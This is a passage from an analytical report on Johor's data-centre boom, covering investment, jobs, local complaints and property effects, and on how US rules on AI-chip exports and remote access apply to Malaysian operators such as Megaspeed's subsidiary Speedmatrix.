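The approved projects account for 28,755 "potential jobs", but the ministers' count does not separate skilled jobs from other work, so it cannot show whether the zone will meet its ten-year target of 20,000 skilled jobs. Only 12,796 of the potential jobs are in projects that companies have implemented, and that figure is not a count of people hired.

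The master plan is late. In July 2026 Onn Hafiz Ghazi, then Johor's caretaker chief minister, argued that its launch need not wait for the leaders' meeting at the end of the year. The federal economy minister, Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, quickly rejected this, according to CNA's *Johor-Singapore SEZ master plan ‘should not be delayed further’, says chief minister* (2026). In late November Akmal postponed the launch again, to early 2027, to take account of Singapore's comments. Investors can use the tax package without a master plan, but they have less information about where the governments will put roads and utilities.

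The Johor Bahru–Singapore Rapid Transit System (RTS) Link, a cross-border railway, is nearly ready. In October the authorities delayed its opening to February 2027 to allow more time for testing, safety certification and regulatory approval (CNA, *Johor Bahru-Singapore RTS Link passenger service delayed to February 2027*, 2026). By 5 December builders had substantially completed the infrastructure on both sides (AsiaOne, *JB-Singapore RTS Link clears key hurdles ahead of expected February 2027 opening*, 2026). The line will carry passengers, so it will matter more to commuters and offices than to data centres.

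### Approved investment and actual spending

Data centres and cloud services accounted for RM123.5 billion of Malaysia's approved investment in January–September 2026, or 35.2% of the total. This is the best evidence of the industry's importance to Malaysia's investment figures, but much weaker evidence of its effect on income.

Approved investment is what companies plan to spend on projects the authorities have cleared. A data-centre company may spend the money over several years as it adds halls, or cancel the later halls if it can't find tenants. The new US chip rules have increased that risk. In the special economic zone, more than half of the investment approved by June 2026 had not yet been implemented in November, which gives a rough idea of the gap between approved and actual spending. The national figure also includes investment outside Johor.

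Much of the money that companies do spend goes abroad. AMRO estimates that about 30% of the value added from capital spending on data centres stays in Malaysia. Most of that comes from construction, which benefits makers of cement, steel and glass. Foreign manufacturers supply most of the servers, networking equipment, generators and cooling systems. If companies spent the full RM123.5 billion and AMRO's estimate held, about RM37 billion would stay in the country.

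Malaysian companies make most of the simple server racks used in smaller colocation centres. Hyperscalers need more complex racks, with computers, power and cooling built in, and some of these come from factories that foreign companies such as Wiwynn and Supermicro run in Malaysia. The zone's tax break for AI supply chains could increase the share made locally if it brings more such factories to Kulai and Sedenak.

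### Who gets the operating income?

Malaysia keeps more of the money once a data centre is running. AMRO estimates that about 70% of the value added in operating costs is domestic, mostly rent and utilities. That estimate may be too high for Johor. Many of its data-centre landlords are foreign, including Singapore's Princeton Digital Group and America's Vantage, so some of the rent probably leaves the country as profit.

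Electricity is the safer source of local income. At YTL Power's figure of 60 sen per kilowatt-hour, a data centre drawing a steady 100 MW would pay about RM526 million a year for electricity, almost 90 times the RM6 million it would pay 50 employees earning RM10,000 a month. But TNB has to pay for fuel and new power lines out of that money, and it serves the whole peninsula.

Johor's government gets only part of the benefit from data centres. Company income tax goes to the federal government, while the states collect revenue from land. Johor can also earn money from the tenants of Sedenak Tech Park through JCorp, which it owns. Both sources of income give the state a reason to welcome data centres even when they employ few people.

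Over the longer term, Malaysia could earn more by selling cloud services abroad and developing software and business services at home. AMRO says local companies' involvement in such work has raised the industry's value in Ireland and Singapore. Johor's growth so far has been mainly in data-centre buildings and the power they use.

### Jobs and wages

Most of a data centre's jobs come before it opens, in planning, design, construction and testing. AMRO estimates that most centres have only 30 to 50 permanent jobs once they open. At that rate, the 31 operating facilities that Baxtel lists in Johor would employ about 900 to 1,600 people, and the 65 projects going through approval would add roughly 2,000 to 3,300. Johor's campuses are larger than average, so the numbers may be higher, but probably not high enough to make data centres a major employer.

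Data centres also need far more investment per job than the zone's other projects. Building 100 MW of data-centre capacity in Malaysia costs about RM3.2–4 billion at the rates Stan reports. A staff of 30 to 50 would put the investment at RM64–133 million per permanent job. The average for all approved projects in the zone is about RM3.1 million per potential job. Even a campus with 200 staff would need at least five times that average per job.

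The zone's job totals are weak evidence that data centres create many jobs, and its wage rules don't show this either. MIDA defines a high-value job as one with a basic salary of at least RM10,000 a month, and it requires new manufacturers on the 5% tax rate to give at least half of these jobs to Malaysians, but data centres that use national schemes face different conditions.

Maintenance, repairs and upgrades add some jobs for outside contractors. Construction work could also last for years if developers build much of what they have planned. If many projects stall, construction jobs will disappear first.

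Data centres struggle to find skilled staff even for their few permanent posts. Malaysia has too few graduates trained in computer infrastructure and cooling, and about 60% of the 1.8 million Malaysians who work abroad are in Singapore. Johor's talent council runs a programme to train data-centre technicians, and Amazon's cloud division has a similar scheme with a federal agency. *S’pore, Malaysia eye more talent flows, have ‘every reason’ to work closer* (Ng and Wong, 2026) reports that the two countries' prime ministers discussed talent flows in December. Easier travel could bring more of Singapore's engineers to Johor, but it could also help Johor's engineers take better-paid jobs in Singapore.

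### Complaints from neighbours

In February 2026 residents of Nusantara Prima and Nusa Bayu, two townships in Iskandar Puteri, protested against a nearby data-centre development, the first such protest in Malaysia. They complained of dust from the construction site. AsiaOne's *Johor's data centre surge unsettles Iskandar Puteri residents, some consider selling homes* (2026) describes other worries in the city, including humming noises, heat and falling enrolment at a kindergarten.

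Dust should mostly stop when construction ends, while noise from cooling equipment can continue for as long as a centre runs. Inspectors can measure both, but it is much harder to show why parents have chosen another kindergarten.

New pylons have upset residents of Eco Botanic, the estate beside TM Nxera's project. Mustaffa reports that The Straits Times used maps and satellite images to count more than 200 transmission towers around Iskandar Puteri, about one in five of which seemed to have gone up since late 2025. Some may be unrelated to data centres, but Natazha Harris of Invest Johor acknowledged that the industry had forced utilities to bring forward upgrades planned for 2030 or 2035.

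Some residents fear that living near high-voltage lines could harm their health. The evidence does not show a risk at the distances discussed, and a professor cited by AsiaOne said the same about homes 200 to 300 metres away.

### Have data centres lowered property values?

The pylons may have made some homes harder to sell, but there is no good measure of the effect yet. Lee Shi Qing, a finance manager, bought a terraced house in Eco Botanic for about RM1 million and put it up for sale after the pylons appeared. She had only two enquiries in six months, which she blamed partly on the number of similar homes on the market.

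Johor already had a property glut, with 4,222 completed homes and 9,946 serviced apartments unsold in the first half of 2026, the most of any Malaysian state. A seller there could wait months for a buyer even if there were no data centre nearby.

Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor Bahru, argues that buyers care about stigma, noise and an ugly view even if the power lines are safe. He thinks homes beside pylons can lose a "significant share" of potential buyers. This is plausible, but he gave no figures. Comparing sale prices for similar homes near the pylons and further away, before and after TNB built the pylons, would provide much stronger evidence.

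### Where should data centres go?

In November 2024, Malaysia's federal government approved planning guidelines that apply mainly to data centres above 1 MW. The guidelines restrict these data centres to commercial and industrial areas and require buffer zones near homes to reduce noise. The buffers do little for people who live beside the power lines that serve the data centres.

TM Nxera declined to comment to Mustaffa on the residents' concerns, and TNB did not respond. Officials and developers have emphasised sustainability more as criticism has grown, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026). Sustainability measures may save water and energy, but they don't address how close the buildings and pylons are to people's homes.

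A state assemblyman called the residents' outcry a "lesson" for Johor and said data centres should not be too near homes, The Straits Times reported. The state still has time to apply that lesson to the 65 projects going through approval. Former plantations such as Sedenak have more room and fewer neighbours than Iskandar Puteri, although new tenants there have had to wait for power and water.

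## Do Johor's data centres give China access to restricted American AI chips?

Johor's data centres almost certainly give China access to restricted American AI chips, mostly by renting them out, which US law generally allowed until 19 November 2026. American officials also suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with a subsidiary in Johor, helped to send chips to China. No one has publicly proved this, or shown that any such chips passed through Johor.

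### Shipping chips and renting them

Chip diversion means shipping export-controlled chips on to a user or country not permitted to have them, such as sending GPUs from Kulai to Shanghai without a US licence. Remote access means using chips over a network from another country, as when a company in Shanghai trains a model on rented GPUs in Kulai.

Until November 2026, US law treated the two very differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls a year later. Suppliers also began to need a licence to provide the chips to any company headquartered in China, even for a data centre in Malaysia.

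In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that its rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, and it repeated this view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Johor that it could not buy.

Some past rentals may have been unlawful, however. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls BIS's new claims about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users "contestable". Some operators that thought they were following the law may still face questions.

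The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell some chips directly to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for those chips.

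In July 2025, after allegations of chip smuggling, Malaysia began requiring a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. The requirement addresses diversion but doesn't restrict remote access, since rented chips stay in Malaysia.

### How much capacity do Chinese customers use?

*Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports industry insiders' estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That would be about 700 MW. No official figure exists to check the estimate against, because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users.

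If the estimate is right, much of this capacity must be in Johor. Knight Frank counted 1,110 MW there in August, which leaves about 290 MW for the rest of the country. Even if Chinese customers used all of that, they would still need about 410 MW in Johor. The national and Johor totals come from different sources and may count capacity differently, so 410 MW is a rough minimum.

The former project manager who told Mustaffa about unused power contracts gave a similar share, suggesting that operators had reserved for Chinese clients half of the capacity they signed for in advance. But people in the same industry may repeat the same estimate, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the figure is right.

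Some of the 700 MW runs social media, online shopping and ordinary cloud services, much of which needs no advanced GPUs, so the figure is also not a measure of restricted chips. The estimate is better evidence of how much the industry depends on Chinese demand than of how much AI computing Chinese companies get.

Teoh reports that Nvidia has its own rules for its cloud partners, which must collect some information about their customers and keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. YTL is one of these partners. The limit applies to each partner separately and doesn't cover every data centre in the country, so the national estimate of about half does not show that anyone has broken it. The limit shows that Nvidia knew and accepted that its partners had Chinese customers.

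### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed is a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out computing on AI chips. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, has an office in Iskandar Puteri. Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at one of YTL's Johor sites, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

As described, this would be remote access, not diversion. It might have been lawful at the time if Alibaba was only renting, but BIS could disagree if the chips were really supplied for Alibaba. YTL Power has denied that its sites helped transfer chips to Chinese customers, but that leaves open whether Speedmatrix was a tenant.

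The American investigation concerns diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) summarises a timeline that the US Commerce and Justice departments published on 17 November:

- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
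- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean police inspected a site and interviewed the company's chief executive at the time.
- The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed as of 24 November. The company denies wrongdoing and has hired lawyers for an internal investigation.

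The case became a political issue in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive resigned and the board reinstated him within two weeks, as *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported. On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" and no foreign government had requested an investigation. But three days later his Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) denied that it had cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia.

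Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of the country. His statement is weak evidence either way because the customs check had not finished. On 19 November a deputy minister told parliament that customs and enforcement agencies would help review chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

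### The Entity List

On 23 November BIS filed a notice adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Companies on the list need a licence to receive controlled American goods, and BIS will normally refuse licences for these seven. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal avenue to protect its reputation.

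The US notice lists three of the seven under Malaysia: Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd, MSFusion Sdn Bhd and PT Megaspeed International. MITI says only Speedmatrix and MSFusion are Malaysian, and Tan describes PT Megaspeed as an Indonesian subsidiary. Probably only two are registered in Malaysia, since "PT" marks an Indonesian limited company and "Sdn Bhd" a Malaysian one.

BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diversion. It did not find that diversion had happened, or identify any chips that had reached unauthorised users or any site they had passed through. The listing therefore confirms only that Washington distrusts a company operating in Johor. The claim that Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba at YTL's site comes from press reports, and the suspicion that chips went from Johor to China remains unproved.

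Almost at once after the listing, MITI had the investment authority MIDA tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. DayOne, a Singapore-based operator that leased 18 MW to Speedmatrix, began telling its lenders on 24 November that it was ending its relationship with the company. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, adds that DayOne is considering a US stock-market listing. That gives it a strong reason to avoid a blacklisted tenant even before any court ruling.

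### The November 2026 rule

A new BIS rule affects the whole industry, not only the seven companies affected by the Entity List. BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. As an "interim final" rule, it already applies, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

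BIS says it aims to treat remote access more like physical shipments. Unusually, its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

Under the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, countries that BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Moving chips between companies within these countries can also require a licence. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are excluded if the supplier reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

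The other part applies worldwide and concerns who uses the chips. Suppliers need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group. BIS will decide applications case by case.

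The two parts together have different consequences for different companies in Johor:

| Who would receive new advanced chips in Johor | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| American company without Chinese customers | No, but the supplier must file reports |
| American company giving Chinese customers "significant" computing power | Yes, because of the customers |
| Malaysian or Singaporean company | Yes, whoever its customers are |
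| Chinese company | Yes, as before |

### How many chips is "significant"?

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,830 TPP per chip

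12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. Each GPU in the GB200 NVL72 systems that YTL installed at Kulai has a TPP of about 40,000, so 300 of them, or just over four racks, would be enough.

The threshold is very low by industry standards. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 758 chips would need roughly 1 MW, less than 0.1% of the capacity running in Johor. Companies train the leading AI models on tens of thousands of chips. The rule will therefore apply to almost any Johor data centre that rents AI computing to Chinese companies on a commercial scale. An Nvidia partner with 1,600 H100s could allocate 48% of them to Chinese customers, stay within Nvidia's 49% limit and still need a US licence.

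According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as if they were one. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips arrive.

### Exceptions and the deadline

The worldwide requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos shown to users of online shops and social networks. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could matter a lot in Johor, where some of the Chinese demand comes from such businesses. Alibaba, for example, might be able to keep renting chips to recommend products but need a licensed provider to train a large language model. The same GPUs can do both jobs, so operators will have to know what their customers are running.

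Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". These would mainly affect their supply of new chips, but few operators could ignore the threat, because AI chips go out of date quickly.

The largest uncertainty is how many licences BIS will grant. BIS reviews applications case by case and may approve some, but an operator can't promise a lender or a tenant that it will get a licence. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported on 17 November that China's Commerce Ministry had warned of countermeasures, which adds to the uncertainty.

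### Effects on investment

Before the rule came out, YTL Power lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November as investors tried to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed. An analyst told Teoh that if Megaspeed used a meaningful share of YTL's capacity, the company could have trouble enforcing contracts and finding new tenants.

Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled pending clarity from Washington, and that delays could last up to six months. The rule has since provided some of that clarity, but it also confirmed that new projects will need licences unless their chips are for American companies. One investment banker said that no lender would finance a company under US investigation.

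Samuel Tan, the Johor Bahru property consultant, told Mustaffa that by late November capital had become "more selective" but had not fled. He said funding could be hard to find for projects that rely mostly on Chinese demand or can't show how they will meet the American requirements.

Industry sources think the rule will spare some data centres, particularly those with established customers and a broad range of cloud services. They are probably right about two groups. Ordinary cloud computing that doesn't use advanced AI chips falls outside the rule, and American hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Amazon can keep importing GPUs for their own use without a licence.

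The American exclusion depends on who receives or uses the chips, not who owns the building, so a Malaysian landlord can benefit if its tenants are American. YTL seems fairly well placed to benefit, since most of its colocation clients at Kulai are reportedly global hyperscalers, although not all hyperscalers are American. Its own cloud business is more exposed, because YTL would need a licence to buy more advanced GPUs even if it had no Chinese customers.

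Neoclouds that rent GPUs to Chinese companies are likely to suffer most. Their landlords could look for American tenants instead, but it is unclear whether there is enough American demand to fill the space. The former project manager's guess that half of the region's future capacity might never be built depends on American demand falling short.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has promised to help enforce the American rules but says it lacks the information to do so. On 18 November Johari said the government was asking Washington to clarify the restrictions and would then notify all 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). On 1 December he told parliament that he had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. CNA's *Malaysia asks US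 for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) also reports the request.

Malaysia's request for a US list of Nvidia AI chip importers reflects a gap in its controls. The country requires a permit to export American AI chips but no licence to import them. Customs officers therefore have no complete record of who has the chips, which makes it hard to notice if some go missing. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the government could use the importers' names to track shipments in a public registry.

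Malaysia has strong reasons to cooperate. BIS has said it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions, and Anwar puts Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States at RM233 billion. But Anwar told parliament that he would not accept conditions that stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia. Approved investment in the first nine months of 2026 included about RM38 billion from China and RM60 billion from the United States.

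These positions are compatible for now, because the rule restricts chips and computing power, not Chinese investment itself. They will be harder to reconcile if Washington also asks Malaysia to police remote access. A list of importers would help customs trace missing chips, but it would not show who was using the remaining chips over the internet. To learn that, Malaysia would have to make data centres disclose their customers.
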